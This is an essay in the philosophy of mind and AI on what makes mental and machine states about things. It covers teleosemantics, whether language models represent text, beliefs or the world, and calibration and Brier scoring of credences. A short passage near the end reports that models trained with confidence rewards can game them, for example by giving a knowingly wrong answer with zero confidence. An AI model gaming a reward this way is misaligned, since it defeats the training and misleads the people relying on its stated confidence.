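1. A thing's function is whatever selection favoured it for doing. Hearts exist today because earlier hearts pumped blood, so pumping blood is the function even of a heart that fails.
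2. Selection can favour an inner state for carrying information that guides behaviour. Frogs ate better if activity in their brains told them where the flies were.
3. Such a state has the function of carrying that information, and is about whatever the information concerns.
4. If the state occurs when there is no fly, it has failed in its function, so it misrepresents.

Selection can include learning as well as evolution. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) credits the philosopher Nicholas Shea with loosening the theory's ties to biology, which makes it easier to apply to artificial networks.

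But evolutionary history may not fully settle what a state represents. Where frogs evolved, flies, food and small dark moving things mostly went together, so selection could have favoured the frog's detector for tracking any of them. Bergman thinks teleosemantics is compatible with a state having several candidate contents, provided they still explain what counts as an error, why the resulting behaviour makes sense and what information the state carries.

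The remaining answer is that people supply the content. A man giving directions can make his fist stand for a petrol station just by meaning it that way, although it doesn't look like one. People build computers for their own purposes, so perhaps a computer's states are about whatever people take them to be about. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) holds that even a sophisticated world-model gets its significance entirely from human interpretation.

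*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) proposes a related view that depends less on what anyone knows about the system's insides. A system's function is what people design, deploy or use it for, and a component's function is what it contributes to the system's function. For example, Roman concrete lasts in seawater because some of its minerals form tiny plates that resist cracks. Forming these plates was the minerals' function because it helped the concrete do what the Romans used it for, even though they knew nothing about the plates. Similarly, if people use a robot to fetch keys, and one of its states helps by carrying information about where the key is, that state represents the key's position, whatever task the robot was originally trained on.

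### Four cases

Abram Demski, an AI researcher who has written in favour of teleosemantics, and Steven Byrnes have both debated this problem with their readers online. Their discussions provide four good tests:

- By an extraordinary accident, spilled ink forms a perfect map of London.
- A blindfolded man in Paris thinks he is in London, and has a detailed but mistaken picture of the streets around him.
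- A woman wonders what is in a stranger's suitcase. It contains a sock.
- A reader knows a man called Scott and follows a blogger called Yvain, without realising that they are the same person.

The theories give different results:

| | Resemblance | Causes | Teleosemantics | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental map | About London | Not about London | Not about London | About London once someone uses it as a map |
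| Man in Paris | An accurate picture of London | Mostly about London, where he learned the streets | A false picture of where he is | Depends on the interpreter |
| Suitcase | Not about the sock | Not about the sock, which has had no effect on her | About whatever is inside | About whatever is inside |
| Scott and Yvain | Could be about two people | About one man | About one man | Depends on the interpreter |

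The man in Paris is the hardest case for the resemblance theory. His picture fits London very well, so the theory implies that he has made no mistake. Its defenders could reply that we should look for the best fit for all his beliefs together, including years of accurate ones about where he was. Demski doubts that this would always give the right answer. He also notes that, on a best-fit theory, beliefs with too many errors for any fit to be clearly best would not be about anything. Teleosemantics handles the case better. The man's sense of place has the function of tracking where he is, so his picture is about the Paris streets around him, and it is false.

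The suitcase example shows that a thought can be about something without resembling it or being caused by it. Teleosemantics can explain this if thoughts have parts. The woman's idea of the suitcase and her idea of being inside something each have their own history, and together they pick out the sock. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ruth Millikan similarly suggests that new items can get their functions from the mechanisms that produce them.

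None of the theories fully explains how the reader can believe that Yvain is in Paris and that Scott is not, if both thoughts are about the same man. Teleological theories are usually meant to explain only what a thought refers to, so another theory is needed to explain how the thinker conceives of it. Byrnes's explanation is that the reader's model has two separate parts for the man, much as an online map might list one restaurant twice under different names. That accounts for the reader's behaviour, but we still need one of the other theories to explain why both parts are about the same man.

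### Demski's case for teleosemantics

Demski's version of the theory is that a symbol means whatever it has been optimised to reflect accurately. He had previously thought of beliefs as maps of the world, but felt that this left something out.

Mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another, can't fully explain what makes a representation about something, because it is the same in both directions. A map reveals as much about the streets as the streets reveal about the map, yet the streets aren't about the map. Demski explains the difference by pointing out that somebody adjusted the map to fit the streets. Likewise, if the robot has recorded that the key is in the drawer and then finds it in the coat, it changes the record.

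Sometimes a robot instead changes the world to match its representation. If its goal is for the key to be in the owner's hand, and the key is in the drawer, it moves the key and keeps the goal. One of Demski's readers pointed out that philosophers already use this "direction of fit" to distinguish beliefs from desires. Demski agreed that a full theory would have to cover both.

The map comparison also seems to require a reader. People can learn about London from ink on paper only because they have beliefs about how to read it. If those beliefs are maps too, they need a reader of their own, and so on forever. Teleosemantics stops the regress by replacing the reader with the process that adjusts the map. Demski compares this to a map that draws itself.

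Another advantage of Demski's account is that it can explain what each mark is about separately. Suppose someone writes a love letter on a map. A theory based on overall fit has to account for everything on the sheet at once. On Demski's account, the lines are about streets because the mapmaker drew them to match streets, and the letter doesn't change that.

Lies are harder to explain because a liar chooses words to create a false belief, not to reflect the facts, so it is unclear why the words should still be about the facts. Demski answers this by separating several kinds of meaning, including what a speaker is trying to achieve and what a whole community tries to keep a word tied to.

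Another reader argued that the regress comes back. If the meaning of "thermodynamics" depends on what people were optimising the concept for, it depends on their goals. Those goals are themselves about things, so we would again be explaining one mind's content by another's. Someone else replied that optimisation does not always require a mind. Evolution favoured frogs that caught flies, although evolution has no concept of a fly.

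This reply succeeds in principle. A mapmaker's intention to draw London depends on her concept of London, which comes from learning, and her ability to learn comes from evolution, which has no goals. But evolution must also determine what the states it produces stand for. Demski explains a map's fit in terms of an "intended correspondence", and evolution intends nothing. Bergman's summary of Millikan's theory suggests how evolution could do this without intentions. The direction in which a frog shoots its tongue depends on the state of its nervous system. Its ancestors' strikes succeeded because a certain rule linked those states to the positions of insects, and that rule fixes what each state stands for.

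### Does reference need a deeper theory?

Byrnes doubts there is a deeper theory to find. In an exchange with a reader of his essay series, he argued that how learning works explains most of what needs explaining. An algorithm that learns to predict often builds a model whose parts resemble parts of the world, because that is an effective way to predict. Such a resemblance is very unlikely to arise by accident.

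Byrnes considers an ordinary map of London a clear case of representation because many of its features match the city, somebody made it by trying to match them, and it helps people find their way. Models produced by predictive learning can meet all three conditions. When something meets only some of them, such as the accidental map, Byrnes would just describe the situation in more detail. He compared arguing about whether the accidental map "really" represents London to arguing about whether viruses are really alive.

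The reader replied that the difficult cases aren't borderline, because a cloud that happens to look like someone doesn't represent that person at all. Also, many ordinary representations don't resemble what they stand for. A stone can replace a missing chess piece, and people can think about whoever is ringing the doorbell or whatever stopped the car from starting.

Byrnes answered that we always know some things about an object and not others. We know that the contents of a suitcase are in the suitcase, that they are tangible and that they are smaller than a bulldozer. A learned model can store this and draw conclusions from it. The reader accepted that, but thought Byrnes had described what was in the model without explaining how any of it came to refer to something outside.

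Byrnes's answer helps with the suitcase, since a model can pick out an unknown object by its location. But something still has to make the model's idea of the suitcase about the suitcase. Byrnes relies on an optimisation process as well as resemblance for this, which brings him close to teleosemantics, a term he said might be relevant. The reader also thought that some kind of optimisation was probably necessary. So Byrnes and the reader agreed on more than it seemed, and mainly disagreed about whether exact conditions for representation are worth looking for.

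Byrnes's approach is enough to predict what a robot will do. It is less useful for deciding whether a system has made a mistake, because that can depend on what its states are about. For instance, if a language model's states are about text, it can represent the text perfectly and still produce a false sentence.

### Do language models represent text, beliefs or the world?

In a thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, an octopus taps an undersea cable between two castaways. It learns the statistical patterns in their messages and begins replying in their place, without knowing what "coconut" stands for. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) asks whether language models are in the same position, or whether their states can be about coconuts regardless of how anyone interprets them.

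*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper from the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, uses teleosemantics to argue that the models' states are about something other than the world. We can reconstruct its argument in five steps:

1. A state represents what selection favoured it for carrying information about.
2. Pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, favours states that carry information about which words occur together.
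3. The activations of a pretrained model therefore represent these co-occurrence statistics.
4. Fine-tuning, which adjusts the model using examples and human judgements of its answers, favours states that help it match what people believe.
5. Fine-tuning therefore redirects the model's representations towards human beliefs, as people express them in texts and judgements.

The case that a model represents people's beliefs rather than the world is strongest where people are wrong, because raters reward the answers they believe. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) similarly argues that language models have access to truths about the world only through the people who provide their text and feedback, who can easily distort those truths. Ruyant, in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, concludes instead that the models represent a class of appropriate texts that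 their makers define.

The ICML paper argues that a system can deal competently with the world without having states directed at it, at least where understanding is concerned.

The best recent case for the other side is the final version of Coelho Mollo and Millière's *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026). It sets two conditions for a state to be about something in the world. The state must carry information about that thing, and selection must have given it the function of doing so.

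The first condition is easier to meet. People write about the world they live in, so their text carries information about it. This link to the world is indirect, but so are many of our own links to things. Most people have never been near enriched uranium and know about it only from others, yet they can still think about it.

To meet the second condition, Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish a model's immediate function, predicting the next token, from the broader functions it performs by predicting, such as describing real situations accurately. Each situation can be described in many ways, so keeping track of the situation and working out which words are likely is more efficient than memorising descriptions, and training can favour it. They cite Othello-GPT, whose internal states track the board because this helps it predict legal moves. They make this claim only for limited domains, and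 put more weight on fine-tuning. When raters prefer the more truthful of two answers, the model's success depends on whether its answers match the world.

Grindrod (2024) finds it odd that fine-tuning should determine whether a model's states are about the world, since it is a minor stage of training and isn't what makes language models impressive. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that how impressive a system is and whether its states are about anything are separate matters, since even simple animals have states that are about things, while a very impressive system might have none.

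Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, makes the argument about prediction precise. Suppose a model puts each possible situation into one of several groups and cannot distinguish situations within a group. The extra prediction error this causes, compared with a model that knows the exact situation, is

extra error = E<sub>c</sub> [ Σ<sub>x</sub> π<sub>x</sub> JS<sub>x</sub>(c) ]

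Here π<sub>x</sub> is the probability of group x, and JS<sub>x</sub>(c) measures how much the next-word probabilities differ between situations in that group, given the preceding text c. E<sub>c</sub> averages over all the training texts. The extra error is zero only if the model never groups together situations that lead to different text.

For example, suppose that the key is equally likely to be in the drawer or the coat, and that "The key is in the" always continues with the correct place. A model that doesn't distinguish the two situations can only guess, which adds one bit to its prediction loss each time. If this phrase makes up one in a thousand of the model's training contexts, this adds 0.001 bits to its average loss. Training can reduce even this small loss by separating the two situations. If no text ever depends on whether the key has a scratch on the back, ignoring the scratch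 doesn't increase the model's loss.

The theorem describes the best possible predictor, which training may not produce. Dalla Riva adds that pressure for simplicity tends to remove distinctions that rarely help. The experiments on real texts are also limited, because the "world states" that a small model had to separate were the languages of translated books such as *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*.

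Neither the theorem nor Othello-GPT shows that a model's states are about the world rather than the text. In the theorem, a model has to separate two situations only if they lead to different text, so its states carry information about both the world and the text. In Othello, the list of moves determines the board. A program generated the training games, so there was never a physical board that could have differed from the list.

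Human beliefs raise a similar problem. Suppose a factory adjusts each new thermometer until it agrees with an old one that reads two degrees too high. The new thermometers will then read two degrees too high as well. The factory selected them for agreeing with the old thermometer, but most people would still say they are wrong about the temperature, because the old thermometer was there to track the temperature. Human beliefs also have the function of tracking the world, so we could say that a model that learns from them represents the world, sometimes wrongly. If we look only at the last stage of selection, we will say instead that it represents beliefs.

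Teleosemantics doesn't make clear how far back to look. This seems to be the kind of indeterminacy Bergman is willing to accept. If so, the candidate contents of a fine-tuned model's state may include both the key's location and people's beliefs about it.

In *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, Cojocariu (2026) objects that this kind of connection is only borrowed. A frog whose detector misfires goes hungry, whereas a language model only has to produce text that satisfies its raters. The uranium example suggests that a borrowed connection can be enough. But people who learn about uranium from books have also handled metals and rocks, while a model trained only on text depends on other people for its entire connection to the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière acknowledge that this difference is substantial.

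Coelho Mollo and Millière's theory also has a strange consequence. Imagine that engineers set an untrained model's weights at random and happen to get exactly the weights of a trained one. The two models would give the same answers, and probes and activation edits would give the same results on both. Yet they hold that the accidental model's states would not be about anything, just as the accidental map is not about London. Even a little fine-tuning could start to change that.

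If use determines content, the accidental model's states could be about the world as soon as someone used it to answer factual questions. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* argues that this view fits interpretability research better, since researchers usually want to explain how a model performs its present tasks, not how it came to exist. The view can't explain content in general, because it relies on people's intentions, which are already about things. But this may not matter for machines that people build and use.

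### Learning from video and action

Video doesn't depend on human beliefs the way text does. A camera records an open drawer even if everyone thinks it is closed. People still choose what to film, but a network that learns to predict the footage has to match what the camera recorded, not what anyone would say about it.

That alone doesn't make its states about drawers. Predicting video might favour only information about pixels, just as predicting text might favour only information about words. Coelho Mollo and Millière consider CLIP, a model that learned to match images with captions, a poor candidate for having states about the world, because its training didn't clearly reward anything beyond the matching. But predicting video can reward distinctions that text leaves out. If the scratch on the key shows in the footage, representing the scratch can help a network predict the footage.

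Adding a body doesn't necessarily help either. In SayCan, a language model broke instructions into steps, and a separate controller moved the robot. The language model did not learn from whether the robot succeeded, so on Coelho Mollo and Millière's account its states gained no new content. RT-2, however, learned to turn images and instructions into robot movements, and this training plausibly favoured states that carry information about objects the robot has to handle. In a later essay, Coelho Mollo and Millière say the same of newer systems such as Google's Gemini Robotics, whose training connects perception, action and success.

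Learning from success offers a way around the argument about human beliefs. Suppose training rewards the household robot only when it has the key in its gripper. If everyone thinks the key is in the drawer but it is in the coat, a state that tracks their belief will send the robot to the wrong place, and training will weaken that state. A state that tracks the key will lead the robot to the reward. This wouldn't work if the robot learned only by copying people's movements, because it would copy their search of the drawer.

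Even a state that tracks the world may not match any human concept. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that the contents of AI systems could be partly or wholly "alien", because these systems learn under very different pressures than people do. If the drawer handle and the coat's zip need the same grip, the robot might represent both as one kind of thing. An engineer who labelled that state "handle" would then think the robot had made a mistake whenever a zip activated the state, when it was representing something the engineer had no word for.

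## When each kind of content is true or false

Once an engineer learns that one of the robot's states stands for "handle or zip", they can judge whether that state is right to be active in front of a zip. The standard for being right also depends on the kind of content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that we call beliefs true or false, memories accurate or inaccurate, and perceptions veridical or illusory.

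### A veridical model of what?

Byrnes calls X, a part of someone's intuitive model, a "veridical" model of Y if the properties of X correspond accurately and straightforwardly to those of Y. Models can be more or less veridical. Byrnes considers his model of his own sock pretty veridical, since the sock exists and is mostly as he thinks it is. Aristotle's model of the Sun was much less veridical, because it included a perfectly smooth surface and a rotating, transparent sphere that carried the Sun around.

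Y can be something non-physical, such as a procedure. For example, mergesort sorts a list by splitting it in half, sorting each half and merging the results. Someone who understands mergesort has a veridical model of that procedure.

A model can also be right in some respects and wrong in others. Suppose a woman hears a voice that seems to come from a metre behind her head. The voice is badly wrong as a model of that part of the room, because nobody is there. But if its words closely follow her own thoughts, it could be a fairly good model of something in her brain, except that it gets the location wrong. Byrnes describes a similar case, in which a concept captures how an algorithm behaves but presents the algorithm as a spirit floating in the room.

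Byrnes wrote that someone who sees the spinning dancer turn clockwise does not have a veridical model of what they are looking at, which is a flat pattern of pixels. A reader objected that the perception is an excellent model of something else, the solid figure that Kayahara presumably rotated on a computer and then reduced to a silhouette. Byrnes replied that even the original program might not determine which way she turns, because the same code might equally well describe a figure turning one way in front of the viewer or the other way seen from behind.

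The objection supports Byrnes's definition more than it threatens it. The same perception can model the figure's shape well and the screen badly. Before we can call the viewer mistaken, we need a reason to judge the perception against one rather than the other, and theories of aboutness are attempts to give one.

### Beliefs and credences

The robot's belief that the key is in the drawer is true if the key is there and false if it isn't. If the key is on a shelf just above the drawer, the robot's model of the flat is closer to being right than if the key were in another city, but the belief is equally false. A false belief is still a mistake even if it has good effects, such as the extra confidence in the kitchen that Hofweber and colleagues imagine for their mistaken head chef.

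A credence of 0.3 is neither true nor false, but we can measure how far it is from the truth. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the credence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. The failed search of the drawer raised the robot's credence that the key is in the coat from 0.3 to 0.81. If the key is in the coat, the squared error falls from 0.49 to about 0.04. If the key was in the drawer all along, the error rises from 0.09 to about 0.66.

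The robot would have been reasonable to update even in that unlucky case. Before the search, it had a 63% chance of finding the key, which would have reduced its error to zero, and a 37% chance of missing it and adopting the new credences. On average, it could expect the search to reduce its squared error from 0.21 to about 0.06.

The squaring matters because it rewards honesty. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, define a proper scoring rule as one whose expected value is lowest when the stated confidence equals the true probability. If the true probability is p and the robot states q, its expected Brier score is

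(q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The robot can't change the second term, so its best choice is to state q = p. The plain difference between credence and outcome doesn't have this property. If the true probability is 0.7, a robot that states 0.7 has an average difference of 0.42, but one that states 1 has an average difference of only 0.30. Training on the plain difference would therefore teach the robot to exaggerate its certainty.

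Other scores are proper too, and philosophers have tried to show which ones measure inaccuracy best. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* describes two sets of conditions that single out the Brier score and a third that allows a wider family of proper scores.

The Brier score also lets us criticise some credences without knowing the facts. Suppose the robot has a credence of 0.6 that the key is in the coat and also 0.6 that it isn't. Its two squared errors add up to 0.52 wherever the key is. Changing both credences to 0.5 would reduce that total to 0.50 in either case, so it is certain to be an improvement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Probabilism* (2011) explains how philosophers use arguments like this to defend the claim that credences should obey the laws of probability.

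### Calibration

One dry day doesn't show that a forecaster was wrong to give a 70% chance of rain, so we have to look at many forecasts. A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days they gave a 70% chance, and likewise for every other probability they use. Dawid proposed this standard in 1982, and *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) cites it.

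Calibration is different from accuracy. Suppose the key is in the coat on 30 days out of 100, and compare three robots:

| Credence that the key is in the coat | Calibrated? | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 every day | Yes | 0.21 |
| 0.9 on days when it is there, 0.1 on other days | No | 0.01 |
| 1 on days when it is there, 0 on other days | Yes | 0 |

The robot that always says 0.3 is perfectly calibrated, but its answer doesn't distinguish one day from another. The underconfident robot is more useful to anyone looking for the key, even though it is not calibrated. The Brier score reflects both accuracy and calibration, which is why *RL-ARC* (2026) uses it to train language models.

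Calibration also depends on which cases we group together. If the key is in the coat on 30% of all days but 80% of rainy days, a credence of 0.3 on a rainy day is calibrated relative to all days but not relative to rainy days. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers who treat calibration as a goal of belief take the grouping to be part of the believer's state of mind, and don't claim that there is one correct grouping.

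Another difficulty is that if a coin is tossed only once, the actual frequency of heads is either 0 or 1, so a credence of 0.5 can't match it. Some philosophers appeal instead to what the frequency would be if the tosses continued, but this makes calibration depend on counterfactuals.

A calibrated language model can produce many falsehoods. Suppose it has to name someone's birthday, which its training text doesn't reveal. It might reasonably give all 365 dates the same probability, but a date picked at random will be wrong 364 times out of 365. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) prove a more general result for arbitrary facts like birthdays. For example, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model trained only to predict that text should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.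 They conclude that a model trained to avoid such falsehoods should be poorly calibrated.

This seems to conflict with *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which calls for calibration to become a main goal of training. But Kalai and colleagues use "calibration" to mean that a model's probabilities match its training text, whereas Hu and colleagues want, among other things, a model's confidence to match how often it is right. A model that says "I don't know" when asked for an obscure birthday may do worse by the first standard and better by the second.

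Damani and colleagues trained a small language model for the second kind of calibration. They gave it one point for a correct answer and subtracted the squared error of its stated confidence. On questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.03, compared with 0.37 for a model rewarded only for correct answers. The two models had similar accuracy, at 62% and 63%. On six other sets of questions, the gap was 0.21, compared with 0.46, so the improvement carried over only partly.

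A proper score can still create bad incentives when combined with a reward for correct answers. With the Brier score, a calibrated model that has a probability p of being right earns p² on average, so it always gains by choosing the likelier answer. The logarithmic score is also proper, but its penalties have no limit. With it, a calibrated model that is right half the time earns 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, but could earn 0 by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating zero confidence in it. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports that models trained with confidence rewards can game them in practice.

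It may also be unclear which number to score as the model's credence. Hu and colleagues report that a model told that a coin lands heads 70% of the time can repeat this figure, yet produce heads at a different rate when it simulates the coin. Its credence would be right judged by its statements but not by its simulated tosses.

### Images

Whether the robot's picture of the open drawer is accurate depends on what the robot is using it to represent. The picture is inaccurate if it represents the drawer now, but it may be accurate if it represents the drawer ten seconds from now. It could also be an inaccurate memory of yesterday. If the robot generates a picture of a drawer for no purpose and with no particular drawer in mind, the picture can't be inaccurate.

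A picture of something imaginary can still be accurate or inaccurate. If the child says that the dragon is green and the robot pictures a red one, the picture doesn't match the child's description, even though the dragon doesn't exist.

Images can be more or less accurate, but no single measure of accuracy suits every purpose. If the robot pictures the key in the right place but the wrong colour, the image is accurate enough to plan a grasp. An image that is perfect except for a missing key may have a lower average error per pixel and still be useless for that.

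Some imagery expresses uncertainty that a single picture can't show. If the robot imagines pulling the handle in ten separate rollouts, and the drawer opens in seven, we shouldn't count the other three as errors when the actual drawer opens. Together, the rollouts express a credence of 0.7 that the drawer will open, which we can score like any other credence.

Perceptual experiences might also assign degrees of confidence, as the philosopher John Morrison argued in a 2016 paper (abstract on PhilArchive). He thinks this would blur the line between veridical and illusory experiences.

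### Counterfactuals

The robot makes no mistake by supposing that the key is in the coat when it is in the drawer. But it can be wrong about what follows from that supposition. For example, it might conclude, "If the key had been in the coat, the search would have taken two minutes." That search never happened, so it is unclear what would make this conclusion true.

Robert Stalnaker (1968) and David Lewis (1973) answered this with possible worlds, which are complete ways things might have been. Roughly, the robot's claim is true if, in the worlds most like ours where the key is in the coat, the search takes two minutes. In those worlds, the coat is still in the hall and the robot still moves at its usual speed.

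Stalnaker and Lewis disagreed about cases where different possible worlds are tied for closest to ours. Suppose nobody tosses a fair coin, and someone says that it would have landed heads if tossed. Worlds where it lands heads seem just as close to ours as worlds where it lands tails. On Lewis's theory, both this claim and the claim that it would have landed tails are false. Stalnaker held that one of the two must be true, but that nothing determines which.

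It is also hard to say what makes one world closer than another. In 1975 Kit Fine considered the claim that if President Nixon had pressed the nuclear button, there would have been a nuclear war. This seems true, but a world where the button fails and life goes on is much more like ours than a world in ruins. Lewis replied that closeness depends first on avoiding large violations of the laws of nature, and then on keeping as much of history as possible exactly the same, while general similarity counts for little. The ruined world can do well on both of the main criteria, because its history could match ours exactly until shortly before Nixon pressed the button.

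Pearl's procedure changes one rule in a causal model and recalculates, which avoids comparing whole worlds. But it only shows what is true according to that model, which may be wrong.

A wrong model can still give the right answer. Suppose the drawer sticks because damp has swollen the wood, but the robot believes the metal runners are rusty. It correctly concludes that the drawer would have opened if it had pulled harder. Its mistake shows only when it considers a different change. It would wrongly expect the drawer to have opened easily if someone had oiled the runners, and would miss that drier air would have helped.

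Counterfactual credences are especially hard to score because there is no outcome to compare them with. The robot can pull harder tomorrow, but the wood may be drier by then, so the result may not show what would have happened if it had pulled harder today.

### Truth in a story

A sentence can be true in a story and false of the world. For example, "Sherlock Holmes lives in Baker Street" is true in Arthur Conan Doyle's stories, but no such detective lived in the actual street.

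Lewis extended his account of counterfactuals to stories in *Truth in Fiction* (1978). On one version, a claim is true in a story if it holds in the worlds closest to ours where someone tells the story as known fact. This explains why Sherlock Holmes has two nostrils even if no story mentions them. If the stories don't settle his blood group, the claim that he is type O is neither true nor false in them.

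Some fiction is inconsistent. Conan Doyle put Dr Watson's war wound in his shoulder in one story and in his leg in another, so no possible world fits everything he wrote about it. Lewis later suggested dividing such stories into consistent fragments, much as he had divided his own conflicting beliefs about Princeton.

In the dragon game, the robot can be wrong about the game or about the flat. It is wrong about the game if it announces that the dragon has flown away when the child has said it is asleep, and wrong about the flat if it tells the owner that there is a dragon in the hall. The robot also needs an ordinary belief that *in the game* there is a dragon in the hall, and this belief is true.

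### False, empty and idealised representations

Aristotle's model of the Sun was wrong about something real, but some models describe things that don't exist. In 1859 the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier proposed that an undiscovered planet or group of smaller bodies near the Sun was disturbing Mercury's orbit. Astronomers searched for the planet, which they named Vulcan, but it didn't exist. Einstein's general relativity later explained the orbit without it.

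Philosophers disagree about whether claims about things that don't exist are false. Suppose the robot believes that the flat's only spare key is in the drawer, but nobody ever made a spare. On Bertrand Russell's account, the belief is false because it includes the claim that there is a spare key. P. F. Strawson thought that a statement like this presupposes that the key exists, so without a spare it is neither true nor false. On either account, the robot would have to delete the spare key from its model, whereas if the key were in the coat, it would have to change the key's location.

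An idealisation is inaccurate on purpose. Astronomers often treat a planet as a single point with all its mass at the centre. They don't believe planets are points, and they stop treating them that way when they study tides. A robot might plan its movements as if a drawer slid without friction. This would be a useful idealisation if the robot switched to a better model whenever the drawer stuck. If it kept pulling gently and expecting the drawer to open, it would have a false belief.

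### Does successful prediction guarantee truth?

William James argued in *Pragmatism* (1907) that true ideas are those that work in the long run, given all our experience. C. S. Peirce, who founded pragmatism, had earlier described truth as the opinion that everyone who investigates is fated to agree on in the end.

There is a good case for connecting truth with success. We can check a model only by using it to predict what we will observe or to decide what to do. If a model passed every test anyone could ever carry out, it would be hard to say what we meant by calling it false. Many philosophers who reject pragmatism also think success is strong evidence of truth. Hilary Putnam argued that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not at least approximately true.

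Limited success isn't enough, since a network can predict orbits almost perfectly and still have the wrong force law. Even surprising predictions can come from a partly false theory. In 1818 Augustin Fresnel submitted a wave theory of light to a competition in Paris. Siméon Poisson, one of the judges, worked out that it implied a bright spot at the centre of a round object's shadow, which he thought absurd. François Arago tested this and found the spot. Yet Fresnel thought that light travelled through an all-pervading material called the ether, which physicists no longer believe in.

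One reply is that the prediction depended only on the part of the theory that was right. Light spreads and interferes like a wave, whatever it travels through. This reply fits Byrnes's view that a model can be veridical in some respects and not others. It also implies that a good prediction supports only the parts of a model that helped produce it.

A pragmatist can accept all this and say that a true model is one that would never fail, however much we tested it. Newton's physics seems to be a counterexample. Newton believed in absolute rest, but his laws predict the same observations whether the whole solar system is at rest or drifting at a constant speed. Bas van Fraassen pointed out that we can therefore construct infinitely many theories, one for each speed, that all predict equally well, though at most one can be true. The pragmatist can reply that if no test could detect absolute speed,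 there is no such thing, and physicists have abandoned the idea.

That reply doesn't work for ordinary facts about the past. Suppose the key was in the coat at noon last Tuesday. Nobody looked, someone has moved it since, and no trace remains of where it was. One model places the key in the coat at that time and another in the drawer, but they agree about everything anyone can observe from now on. The two models will therefore always be equally successful, even though the second is false.

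The pragmatist's best answer is that anyone who had looked on Tuesday would have found the key in the coat. That is true, but nobody looked, so this counterfactual can't add to either model's predictive success.
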